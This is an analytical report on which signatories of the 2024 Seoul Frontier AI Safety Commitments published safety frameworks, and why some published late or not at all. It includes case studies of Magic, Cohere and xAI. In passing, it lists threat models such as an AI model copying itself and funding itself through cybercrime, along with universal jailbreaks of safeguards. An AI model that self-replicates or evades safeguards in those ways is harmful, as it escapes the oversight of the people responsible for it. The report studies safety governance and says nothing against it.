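# Why some AI developers published safety frameworks late or never: evaluation capacity, home-government pressure and business model

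## What the Seoul signatories promised and which of them did not publish

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises that sixteen AI developers made to the British and South Korean governments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Four more developers signed in February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, a document setting out how it will identify, evaluate and limit severe risks from its most advanced models, with thresholds that trigger action. Twelve of the twenty have published one. IBM and Samsung published other documents instead. The remaining six (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI) had not published one when outside trackers last checked.

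It is unclear why these companies did not publish safety frameworks. They may have lacked the people and money to evaluate their models for severe risks. Their home governments may never have pressed them to publish, or may have preferred that they didn't. Or a framework may have been irrelevant or commercially costly, given what they build and sell.

### What a safety framework contains

Most frameworks are built around an if-then rule. The developer picks the kinds of catastrophe it worries about, most often biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research. For each one, it works out a threat model, a plausible route from the model's abilities to the harm. It sets a threshold at the point on that route where the model's help would start to matter. To check whether a model has reached the threshold, the developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether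 the model can give substantial help with severe harm.

If a model has a dangerous capability, the developer has promised to follow a plan it wrote beforehand. The plan includes tighter security around the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run, and controls on what users can get the released model to do. If those measures prove too weak, the developer is to hold back the release or stop development.

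Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives someone with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until its safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if, for instance, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

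The nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve published frameworks. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine have conditions for calling off a release, and eight have conditions for stopping development. The three without thresholds come from the South Korean internet company Naver, the Canadian developer Cohere and the chip designer Nvidia.

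*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses a more demanding standard than METR's list of elements. The standard, taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, requires a developer to state the maximum risk it will accept and to name who inside the company decides and who checks the decision. The twelve scored between 8 and 34 percent against it. Publishing a framework is therefore a low bar, and some developers met it with documents that lack a central part of what they had promised.

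### The promise and its deadline

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, commits its signatories to develop their frontier models responsibly and to demonstrate this by publishing "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, in France. The summit took place in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, so the developers had a little under nine months.

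Eight numbered commitments follow, and the first four correspond closely to the parts of a safety framework. Signatories promise to assess the risks of their models across the whole life cycle, including before release. They will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how they chose them, and give specific examples. They will also describe the mitigations that keep risk below those thresholds and set out a process to follow if a model crosses a threshold, which in the extreme means not developing or deploying the model. The other four commitments cover continued investment in carrying out the first four, internal roles and resources, public transparency, and the involvement of outsiders.

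The commitments mention home governments repeatedly, always in an advisory role. Governments may run evaluations, give input on thresholds "as appropriate", and receive details that a company does not want to make public. The commitments do not assign any government to check whether companies publish their frameworks.

The Seoul text sets no penalty for a missed deadline and no procedure for dealing with one. A signatory that let the date pass risked some bad press. By contrast, California's Senate Bill 53 of September 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and, as Stelling and colleagues note, provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation.

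The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, which the signatories defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A developer whose models trail the leaders could therefore argue that it has nothing to write a framework about. This argument has some force for the commitments on testing and mitigation. It is weaker for the promise to publish, because each organisation promised under its own name to publish by a set date, when several of them were already behind the leaders.

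The other passage is an exception to the transparency commitment. Signatories may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. This lets a company leave information out of its framework, but it is hard to read as permission to publish no framework, because the promise to publish appears in the opening paragraph without any such exception.

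The companies seem to have understood the deal at the time as a promise to publish. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), which announced the deal, states that each company will publish a safety framework if it has not already done so. In a statement under his name in the release, Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the American start-up Inflection AI, looked forward to "discussing our safety framework" at the French summit. Peng Zhang, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu, also quoted there, spoke of a "crucial responsibility" to ensure AI safety. Neither company had a published framework at the end of 2025.

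Three of the sixteen signatories already had safety frameworks when they signed, according to METR's first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, and Google DeepMind had adopted its own in 2024. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) dates OpenAI's to December 2023. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, treats these three documents as the models for the commitments. The other thirteen signatories still had to write a framework, and six of them published one by the agreed deadline, the Paris summit. Naver published in 2024, and Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon in February 2025. Of the remaining seven, Elon Musk's company xAI had a draft, IBM and Samsung produced documents of another kind, and four produced nothing.

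Four more companies joined the official list on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax, which makes language models and character chatbots, and 01.AI, which specialises in open-source language models. Magic already had a policy. The other three signed just before the deadline, so it would be harsh to hold them to it. It is more telling that MiniMax and 01.AI then went at least ten months without a framework.

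### The count at the deadline and since

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, produced the first public tally by grading the original sixteen signatories, and announced the results on 19 February 2025. It found that ten had not publicly fulfilled the whole promise. Six received an F, and Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. The *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency, reports that The Midas Project's tracker showed six signatories fully meeting the commitments, four partly meeting them and six falling short.

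At least one of the ten companies, Meta, had published a framework that same month. The Midas Project was assessing whether each company had delivered everything in the Seoul text, which is a stricter test than whether a framework exists and leaves more to the grader's judgment.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of published frameworks, had twelve entries in early December 2025. It separately listed six signatories as not having published, and a note distinguished IBM and Samsung from both groups. The statuses below follow that division and give a date for each absence.

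| Signatory | Home country | First framework | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | September 2023 | On time |
| OpenAI | United States | December 2023 | On time |
| Google (Google DeepMind) | United States | 2024, before the Seoul summit | On time |
| Magic (signed February 2025) | United States | 2024 | On time |
| Naver | South Korea | 2024 | On time |
| Meta | United States | February 2025 | On time |
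| G42 | United Arab Emirates | February 2025 | On time |
| Cohere | Canada | February 2025 | On time |
| Microsoft | United States | February 2025 | On time |
| Amazon | United States | February 2025 | On time |
| xAI | United States | August 2025 (draft in February 2025) | Late |
| Nvidia (signed February 2025) | United States | 2025 | Published; month uncertain |
| IBM | United States | None | Substitute document; no framework as of December 2025 |
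| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | None | Substitute document; no severe-risk framework as of December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | France | None | Nothing as of 3 June 2026 |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | China | None | Nothing as of 3 June 2026 |
| Inflection AI | United States | None | Nothing as of December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | None | Nothing as of December 2025 |
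| MiniMax (signed February 2025) | China | None | Nothing as of December 2025 |
| 01.AI (signed February 2025) | China | None | Nothing as of December 2025 |

The June 2026 dates come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, grades and compares nine AI companies using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The *AI Safety Index* lists Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) as signatories whose framework "is not published", and urges both to publish one.

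The index does not cover the other four, so the information on them is older. In a December 2025 paper, Stelling and colleagues named the same six non-publishers as METR. They revised the paper after February 2026 without changing the list, which is some reason to think none of the six had published a framework by then. None of these sources is as recent as December 2026. American and European deadlines have pushed several companies to publish or rewrite their frameworks this year, so it would not be very surprising if any of the six had since published a first one.

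### Why the trackers disagree

Published counts of the signatories that did not publish a framework range from six to eight, though a reader who mistakes the Midas Project's number for such a count gets ten. The counts differ almost entirely because people disagree about what qualifies as a framework.

Counts of the Seoul signatories that did not fulfil their promise differ, at six and eight, because of IBM and Samsung. Stelling and colleagues count twelve companies that fulfilled the promise and six that did not, with IBM and Samsung in neither group. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, sort all twenty signatories into two groups and count eight that have not fulfilled it. In a March 2025 footnote, METR (2025) said that IBM and Samsung had published "similar documents" in response to Seoul. But by December METR described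 IBM's document as a summary of existing governance practices, without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's as a framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on the phone or appliance itself.

Eight seems the better count for judging who kept the promise, since the signatories specifically undertook to address severe risks. But IBM and Samsung did write something, and their reasons for not writing the document they had promised may differ from Mistral's or Zhipu's reasons for writing none. It makes sense to keep the two groups separate when looking for causes.

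Drafts are a smaller problem, and in practice they matter only for xAI. The company met the deadline if its February 2025 draft counts, but was six months late if only the final version of August 2025 does. The Midas Project listed xAI as falling short in February, and Stelling and colleagues, writing after the final version came out, listed it among the companies that had fulfilled their commitment; both were correct at the time. Some tallies also make it unclear what counts as publishing. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update that November, counts at least twelve companies that had "published or announced" a framework, which could include companies that had only announced one.

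Mistral may have written a safety framework that the public cannot read. The company has signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. A private framework would not fulfil the Seoul promise, which was to publish one. But it would matter a great deal in explaining why Mistral has not published, because it would show that the company had the means to write one.

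The absence of published safety tests is weak evidence that a developer ran none. Zhang and colleagues mention reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that never signed the Seoul commitments, evaluated its models for self-replication and cyberattack capabilities but did not disclose the evaluations.

The count by country also depends on what qualifies as a published framework. By METR's classification, nine of the eleven American signatories published one, as did three of the nine from elsewhere (Cohere, G42 and Naver). Including IBM's and Samsung's documents raises the figures to ten of eleven and four of nine. The Seoul text asks for capability thresholds, which METR did not find in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. Requiring them lowers the figures to eight of eleven and one of nine, the one being G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi. Under every definition, American signatories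 published at a higher rate and the same six companies count as non-publishers, including all three Chinese signatories and the only French one.

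## The three explanations and what each one predicts

Differences between governments could explain the gap between American signatories and the rest. But the American group also includes some of the richest AI developers in the world and several that make the most advanced models, so the same gap would appear if only money and staff mattered, or only the kind of model a company sells. Choosing between the explanations requires predictions on which they disagree.

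### From cause to missing framework

According to the capacity explanation, some companies lack the people to write a safety framework, which takes knowledge of biological weapons and cyberattacks as well as language models. Without such people, a company cannot pick a threshold that it would know how to test, so it puts the framework off for other work and misses the deadline.

If limited evaluation capacity is the explanation, the non-publishers should be smaller than the publishers, or at least have fewer evaluation staff. Companies with moderate capacity should have published late, or published a framework with little detail. A non-publisher should produce a framework once it gets help, such as a few expert hires or a contract with an outside evaluator. A wealthy company with an established safety team and no framework would count against the explanation, as would a tiny company that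 published on time.

Lack of evaluation capacity explains a poor framework more easily than a missing one, because writing down a plan to evaluate models costs much less than evaluating them. A company that cannot run a biological test can still state the point at which it would pay someone else to run one.

According to the home-state explanation, whether a company publishes a safety framework depends on how much pressure its own government puts on it. Officials can ask for the framework in private, make it a condition of public contracts, or require it by law. They can also let a national champion know that they would rather it focused on catching up with American developers. The company goes along because it depends on the government for contracts, permits or computing power. If this explanation is right, developers in the same country should behave alike even when they differ in size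 and product, and their behaviour should change soon after government policy does.

When some companies in a country published frameworks and others didn't, what that shows about government pressure depends on what the government did. If it discouraged frameworks, none of its companies should have published, and even one that did is strong evidence against the explanation. If it just never asked for them, a split is unsurprising, but something other than the government has to explain which companies published. Timing is the only good test of this milder claim. If it is right, companies that ignored the promise for a year should publish once their government starts asking for frameworks.

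Pressure from foreign governments makes the home-government explanation harder to test. The EU's AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever their developer is based, so a company could publish to satisfy European customers even if its own government's position hadn't changed. A framework that appears just after a foreign law takes effect is evidence that pressure works, but not that the pressure came from the company's own government.

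The business-model explanation has two versions, which apply to different companies. In one, the company makes products such as an assistant that runs on a phone or a modest model that sorts office documents. Nobody inside the company pushes for a framework because it would describe dangers that these products could not pose. This version predicts that non-publishers' best models fall below the frontier thresholds, and that a company will publish a framework when it trains a much bigger model.

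The other possibility is that the models are capable enough to warrant a framework, but publishing one would hurt sales. This is clearest for open-weight developers, who can't recall a model or stop users from removing its safeguards once anyone can download it. Promising not to release a dangerous model without effective safeguards could therefore mean promising not to release it at all. This explanation predicts that the non-publishers are open-weight developers fairly close to the frontier, and that they become more willing to publish if they start keeping their best models closed. Meta doesn't fit this prediction well, since it was known for open weights when it published its framework.

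Being far below the frontier is also a weaker reason for not publishing a framework than it seems, because a company in that position has the easiest one to write. It needs only a couple of pages explaining why its models pose no severe risk and stating when it would reassess that judgment.

All three explanations predict that a small developer of modest open models will publish no framework if its government takes no interest in the matter, so such a case doesn't help in choosing between them. Changes in a company's circumstances are more useful. Free help with evaluations should lead a company to publish if capacity was the obstacle, but should make no difference if the company was worried about its sales. A new law at home should lead a company to publish if it was waiting for its government to act. Developing a much larger model should have the same effect on a company that thought frameworks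 irrelevant, but would make publishing harder for a company without evaluators.

### Which models fall below the frontier

The irrelevance explanation depends on how "frontier model" is defined, and the available definitions differ considerably. The Seoul text compares a model with the most advanced ones in existence and gives no numerical threshold. Under that relative standard, a model that matched the leaders in May 2024 could have been well behind them by the February 2025 deadline. The signatories also set their own risk thresholds, and Tech Monitor noted at the time that they had not agreed on a common, precise definition of those thresholds.

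Legislators have preferred training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Developers can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

| Rule | What it covers | What the developer owes | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | General-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced; no compute figure | A public safety framework | Voluntary; due by the Paris summit of February 2025 |
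| EU AI Act | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP | Model evaluation, risk mitigation and incident reports to the authorities | August 2025 |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Models above 10^26 operations, from developers with annual revenue above $500 million | A public safety framework | January 2026 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI that passes 10^26 FLOP, uses state-of-the-art technology and risks a broad, serious impact on life, safety and basic rights | Risk management across the life cycle, with results submitted to the science ministry | January 2026 |

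The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption of systemic risk. Under Articles 51 and 52 of the AI Act, a provider above it can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it. California's test is more mechanical. A developer counts the compute used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and adds its affiliates' revenue to its own. A developer that exceeds the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold must publish a shorter transparency report when it releases a model, but does not have to publish a framework.

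BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), the software industry trade association's comments on a draft South Korean safety notice, explains that the duties apply only if a model meets all three conditions, not just the one on compute. The draft notice counts computation used for data preparation and fine-tuning towards the total, but lets a developer leave out computation that did not materially improve the model. BSA objects that the draft never defines a material improvement. It also expects that a working group the ministry set up in March 2026 will consider whether compute is still the right measure.

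Korean enforcement has been light so far. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for exporters from the US International Trade Administration, describes a grace period of at least a year in which the ministry will generally hold off on investigations and fines, except after serious harm such as a death. Any effect of Korean law on Korean companies in 2026 will therefore probably be weak.

Of these jurisdictions, only California requires a company to publish its whole framework. A developer can satisfy the European and Korean rules with documents that only officials read. It would then be doing much of the work that the Seoul commitments describe but would still count as a non-publisher.

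Few developers disclose their training compute, but a rule of thumb gives a fair estimate for language models:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Parameters are the model's weights. Tokens are pieces of text, roughly words or parts of words, that the model processes during training, and a token counts each time the developer uses it. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer does per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more.

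Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is a little below the European threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on the same text would take 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold but only about a third of the Californian and Korean ones. A claim that a company is "below the threshold" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which threshold.

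The formula has known gaps. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula should count only the active parameters. It also misses some of the computation in reinforcement learning, where the model generates large amounts of its own text to learn from. The estimate is too rough to show whether a model near a threshold has crossed it, but it can show that a model falls short by a factor of ten. Compute is also only an indirect measure of danger, since a more efficient developer can build an equally capable model with fewer operations.

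### Earlier promises without penalties

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about why states break unenforceable agreements. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) argues that governments seldom set out to violate a treaty, and that apparent breaches more often come from ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that large changes take.

Chayes and Chayes's best example of incapacity is a reporting requirement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, required each member state to report how much of them it consumed every year. Four years later, only about half the members had fully complied. An expert group found that most of the states that had not reported were developing countries, most of which could not do so without technical assistance. Chayes and Chayes also observe that any state, however poor, can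 refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, whereas a promise to do something takes resources. A promise to publish a framework is a promise to do something, so keeping it takes resources too.

Governments also exploit ambiguity, often designing an action to fit the letter of an agreement and leaving others to argue about the spirit. When trade rules forbade import quotas, for example, the Nixon administration had Japanese steelmakers "volunteer" to limit their sales to the United States. IBM's and Samsung's substitute documents could be a mild version of this, but the companies that wrote nothing cannot claim to have met even the letter of their agreement.

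There is evidence against the capacity account even for states. Under the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol on air pollution, states with more political capacity complied no better than those with less. Chayes and Chayes themselves acknowledge that some governments sign human rights treaties to please an audience, with little intention of carrying them out. AI companies also had an audience in Seoul, so it is reasonable to suspect that some of them did the same.

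Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that states comply so well because most treaties require little. They compare the optimists to a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals, hears few wrong notes at its next concerts, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, so a high rate of compliance doesn't show that they would keep a demanding promise without enforcement.

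They measure difficulty by the "depth" of an agreement, meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to hold both to a cut of 5 percent. Beyond a cut of about 37 percent, even the threat of permanent retaliation fails because cheating is too profitable.

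The same text can be a deep commitment for one AI company and a shallow one for another. The three companies that already had frameworks when they signed could keep the promise to publish without doing anything new. Of the other thirteen original signatories, six met the deadline. That is roughly the pattern Downs and colleagues would expect, although six new frameworks with no penalty expected is more than a strict reading of their argument allows, unless some of the six companies would have published anyway.

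The depth of the promise doesn't explain why it was harder for some companies to keep than for others. The cost could come from hiring evaluators or from losing sales. The two camps differ mainly on the remedy. Chayes and Chayes would expect technical help to produce many of the missing frameworks, while Downs and colleagues would expect little change until failing to publish has consequences.

Evidence from companies is closer to the case of AI developers. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examines Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry created in 1989 after the Bhopal disaster and years of falling public trust. Every member of the industry's main trade association had to adopt the programme's codes of practice. Each company set its own targets, much as each AI developer sets its own thresholds. The programme did not require outside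 checks of the results, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

The study covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. King and Lenox weighted each plant's toxic emissions by how poisonous they were and compared them with the emissions expected from a plant of that size in the same industry. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, as were large and well-known firms. After joining, members cut their relative emissions no faster than non-members. In some models, members improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms.

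They contrast this with the nuclear power industry, where self-regulation reportedly worked well. A government regulator backed the industry body and could inspect or shut down plants. Responsible Care seems to have improved later. King reports in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that after changes to the programme, its members became more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste.

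The chemical case makes complete silence more puzzling. Some chemical firms apparently adopted the outward form of their pledge and skimped on the substance. An AI company that wanted the good name of a pledge without the effort should likewise have published a vague framework. It had more reason to do so, because anyone can see that a framework is missing, while outsiders need years of emissions data to catch a polluter. Some companies still published nothing, which suggests either that they expected almost no embarrassment or that even a vague document would have had some drawback for them.

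The comparison with states is weaker. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments had to collect data from industries they barely supervised, whereas an AI company reports on its own plans and can buy the expertise it lacks. States can also retaliate by matching another country's tariff increase, but Anthropic gains nothing by withdrawing its framework in response to Mistral not having one. Companies, unlike states, are subject to a government, so the home-state explanation has no close counterpart in the debate about treaties and has to rest on evidence from the companies themselves.

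### Comparing companies that are alike

A matched comparison takes two developers that share one suspected cause but differ in whether they published. Nothing they share can by itself explain that difference. The United Arab Emirates and South Korea each have two signatories, one that published a framework for severe risks or something close to it and one that did not. The United States has several of each. Comparing developers within each country holds the home government roughly constant, which makes it possible to look at size, staff and products.

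China and France offer no such pair, since none of their signatories published a safety framework. The alternative is to compare companies across borders, such as Mistral and Cohere, which are both based outside the United States and sell language models to businesses. If their outcomes differ, the home government could explain it, but so could any other difference between the two companies.

Even a comparison of well-matched companies only rules out a cause that works alone. For example, a government's indifference might matter a great deal to a company with three evaluation staff but not at all to one with fifty. Two companies from the same country may also face different government pressure if the state owns one of them or buys most of what it sells.

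The number of cases is also small. Treating each explanation as a yes-or-no question gives eight possible combinations of answers, with two or three companies in each if spread evenly. In fact, the companies cluster in some combinations and leave others empty. Even the American lead is fragile. If the twelve frameworks had been distributed at random among the signatories, the eleven American companies would have received nine or more, as they did, about one time in 25. If one fewer American company and one more foreign company had published, chance would produce a gap at least as large as that smaller one about one time in five.

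Developers also chose whether to sign, and the earlier research suggests that this could distort the sample in either direction. The signatories are unusually compliant if they signed because the promise would require little of them, as Downs and colleagues would suspect, but unusually unreliable if they signed to shield themselves from criticism, like the dirtier chemical firms. Either way, DeepSeek and other developers that never signed are missing from the count of broken promises.

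Selection can create patterns among the signatories that do not exist among AI developers in general. Suppose a company signs if it has plenty of safety staff or if its government presses it to. The signatories with few safety staff will then mostly be those whose governments pressed them. If they later fail to publish, government pressure will seem to have made publication less likely, when the cause was a shortage of staff.

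Following one company over time avoids some of these problems, because its nationality and its decision to sign stay fixed while its staff, its models or the law changes. The order of events then matters a great deal, but several things changed at about the same time. The European duties began in August 2025 and the Californian and Korean ones in January 2026, while developers were training larger models and had more published frameworks to copy from. If one of the six published its first framework in 2026, that would fit more than one explanation unless the company's own account or its earlier drafts showed what had held it back.

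## What publishing a framework takes: Magic, Cohere and xAI

The capacity explanation assumes that publishing a safety framework is expensive, but the cost depends on the part of the work. Writing a framework takes a few people who have read the existing ones and some of management's time. Running dangerous-capability evaluations takes specialists in biology and computer security, and the most convincing tests also need human volunteers. Acting on the results could cost far more than either, because a company may have to delay or cancel a model it has already paid to train.

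The Seoul signatories promised to do all of this, but the Paris deadline applied only to publishing the framework. A company could therefore meet the deadline before it was able to run any dangerous-capability evaluations.

### A start-up with 23 people

Magic, which builds AI for writing software, published its AGI Readiness Policy before it signed the Seoul commitments. The policy came out early enough for METR's 2024 comparison of frameworks to link to it.

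Magic reported a staff of only 23, the use of 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and $515 million in total funding, $320 million of it new, in *100M Token Context Windows* (29 August 2024). McKay's *Magic Secures $320M Funding, Partners with Google Cloud for AI Supercomputers* puts the total at $465 million. On either figure, Magic had raised more than $20 million per employee. Its case is good evidence that publishing a framework doesn't take many people, but we can learn little from it about companies that are short of money.

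Magic's policy lists four dangers: cyberattacks, automated AI research, help with biological weapons, and a model that copies itself and funds itself through cybercrime. It gives an illustrative danger level for each. A model would reach the cyberattack level if, for example, it made finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker. Magic did not yet have detailed tests for these levels, but it promised to develop them, with expert advice, before deploying frontier coding models.

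Until then, Magic relies on coding benchmarks, including LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. If a model scores above 50 percent at the end of a training run, Magic must add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations and safeguards to its policy before it releases the model or develops it much further. If the evaluations aren't ready by then, Magic must halt development until they are. The engineers run the benchmarks, and one staff member reports the scores to the board every quarter.

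The 50 percent mark was close to the best score at the time. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models trail the leaders, lists a score of 48.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on problems from April to June 2024. Magic was far behind that. It said its prototype coding model was several orders of magnitude smaller than frontier models.

It is unclear whether Magic ever had to act on the promise. In December 2025, METR's list of frameworks showed later updates for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, but none for Magic. So Magic had apparently not added the full system of evaluations to its policy, either because no model had passed the threshold or because the company had let the promise lapse.

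Magic also seems to have wanted a policy. In the August 2024 post, while it was still looking for a head of security, Magic argued that sufficiently advanced AI deserves the same care as the nuclear industry and said it wanted to push for higher regulatory standards. A company with a similar staff and less interest in the subject might well have published nothing, but its lack of interest would explain that better than its staffing would.

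### Putting off the expensive part

The template turns Magic's approach into a form that any developer behind the frontier can fill in. The developer tests its best model on public benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. It adds a few that relate more closely to dangerous capabilities, such as ProtocolQA (laboratory procedures) and eyeballvul (finding software vulnerabilities). It then chooses a cutoff for each benchmark well below the scores of human experts and the leading models of early 2024. On ProtocolQA, for example, human experts score 79 percent and OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 57.4 percent, so a cautious developer might choose 45 percent.

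The developer may treat a model as safe from catastrophic risk if it scores below every cutoff and wasn't specially trained on biological data. The developer must still publish the scores with each release, forecast how much training compute would take a model past the cutoffs, and consult an outside auditor every three to six months. One or two engineers could probably do this alongside their other work.

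Once a model passes any cutoff, the work becomes much heavier. The developer might ask people without relevant expertise to attempt harmless tasks that resemble weapons work, some with the model's help and some without, and compare the results. Before training its leading model further, it must write a safety case and have a third party approve it. The safety case argues, with evidence, that the next model will not cross a danger threshold without adequate safeguards. The developer repeats the full evaluation at least every six months, and sooner for a model with four times the effective compute of the last one it evaluated. It halts frontier development if it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security is good enough for the model.

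So a developer with few evaluators can publish a serious framework and leave most of the work for later. METR even allows it to rely on other companies' test results, by arguing that its model is generally weaker than one they have already tested. G42 wrote a similar shortcut into its framework.

The template cites a paper from December 2024, so it was not available for most of the nine months between Seoul and Paris. Other help was available. Cohere (2025) thanks researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, two research and advocacy groups, for reviewing its framework. METR offers to talk to frontier developers that are considering writing a framework. Since August 2025, companies have also been able to copy freely from METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is in the public domain. A lack of drafting skill therefore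 poorly explains why a company still had no framework at the end of 2025.

Deferral would not last long for a developer that kept up with the field. The cutoffs refer to the models of early 2024, so it would have passed them within a year or two. It would then face requirements like those in the example framework, which METR wrote for frontier developers. Under that framework, before releasing a model that could guide non-experts in making chemical or biological weapons, a developer has to verify that thousands of hours of deliberate attacks cannot find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards. It also cannot release the model's weights openly. An open-weight company could not remove that restriction by hiring more evaluation staff.

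### A framework for business software

Cohere left catastrophic risks out of its framework's thresholds. Cohere (2025) announced the framework on 11 February, the last day of the Paris summit, and described it as part of several industry commitments.

Cohere's 19-page framework starts from how business customers use the company's models, such as to summarise financial information or answer questions about company policy, often on private servers that Cohere cannot see into. Cohere rates four example harms by likelihood and severity in that setting. It rates a discriminatory summary of a job applicant's CV high on both. It rates malware high to very high for severity but low for likelihood, because employers usually control what staff may do with internal tools. Cohere acknowledges that the same models would pose different risks in a consumer chatbot.

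Cohere explains why it doesn't use thresholds for catastrophic risk. It argues that studies of these dangers lack mature methods. In its view, research on biological weapons focuses on access to information, neglects the other steps an attacker would have to complete, and doesn't systematically compare language models with the internet. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

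Cohere's "bright line" for releasing a model is that tests show no significant regressions from the versions it has already launched. Its chief scientist makes the final decision. This rule is weak because it only compares Cohere's models with each other. If the tests measure only refusals, a new model that refuses malware requests as often as the old one would pass, even if it writes much better malware when it fails to refuse.

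The commitments in the Seoul text archived by AGORA go further than this and include thresholds of intolerable risk. A rule against regressions cannot set such a threshold, because it would approve a model just as dangerous as a dangerous predecessor. Cohere could reply that signatories set their own thresholds and that malware can do severe harm, but neither point fixes this problem. METR also found no conditions in the framework for halting development or deployment. Cohere kept its promise to publish a framework on time, but it did not keep its promises about the contents. A strict reader would put its framework closer to IBM's and Samsung's substitute documents than to Anthropic's framework.

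Cohere measures bias, pays outsiders to try to break into its systems, and runs red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It published a safety framework even though none of this work tests whether a model could help with a biological weapon.

Cohere's case also counts against the version of the business-model explanation in which companies don't publish frameworks because frontier thresholds seem irrelevant to their products. Cohere held a similar view, but it published a framework anyway and stated the view there. Its business seems to have determined what went into the framework, rather than whether it published one.

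### A wealthy company that published late

xAI had neither Magic's small staff nor Cohere's distance from the frontier. It had raised billions of dollars, and Stelling and colleagues class it among the five leading developers by model capabilities. If money and technical talent were enough, it should have published on time.

xAI (2025) released a draft on 10 February, the first day of the Paris summit. It described the document as a first iteration that would apply only to "future models not currently in development", and planned to release an updated version within three months. xAI (2025) reissued the draft ten days later with the same plan.

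xAI's three-month deadline passed on 10 May without a new version of the draft, as The Midas Project pointed out. Çelebi (2025) reported the missed deadline four days later in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quotes a TechCrunch report that also covers other criticism of xAI's approach to safety, including a finding that its chatbot Grok would undress photos of women on request. Both accounts wrongly place the eight-page draft at the Seoul summit, which took place nine months before the draft appeared.

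xAI's final framework is dated 20 August 2025, more than three months after the deadline the company had set itself. xAI described the draft it brought to Paris as an early version meant for later systems. That reasonably explains why the draft was unfinished, but not why xAI then missed the deadline.

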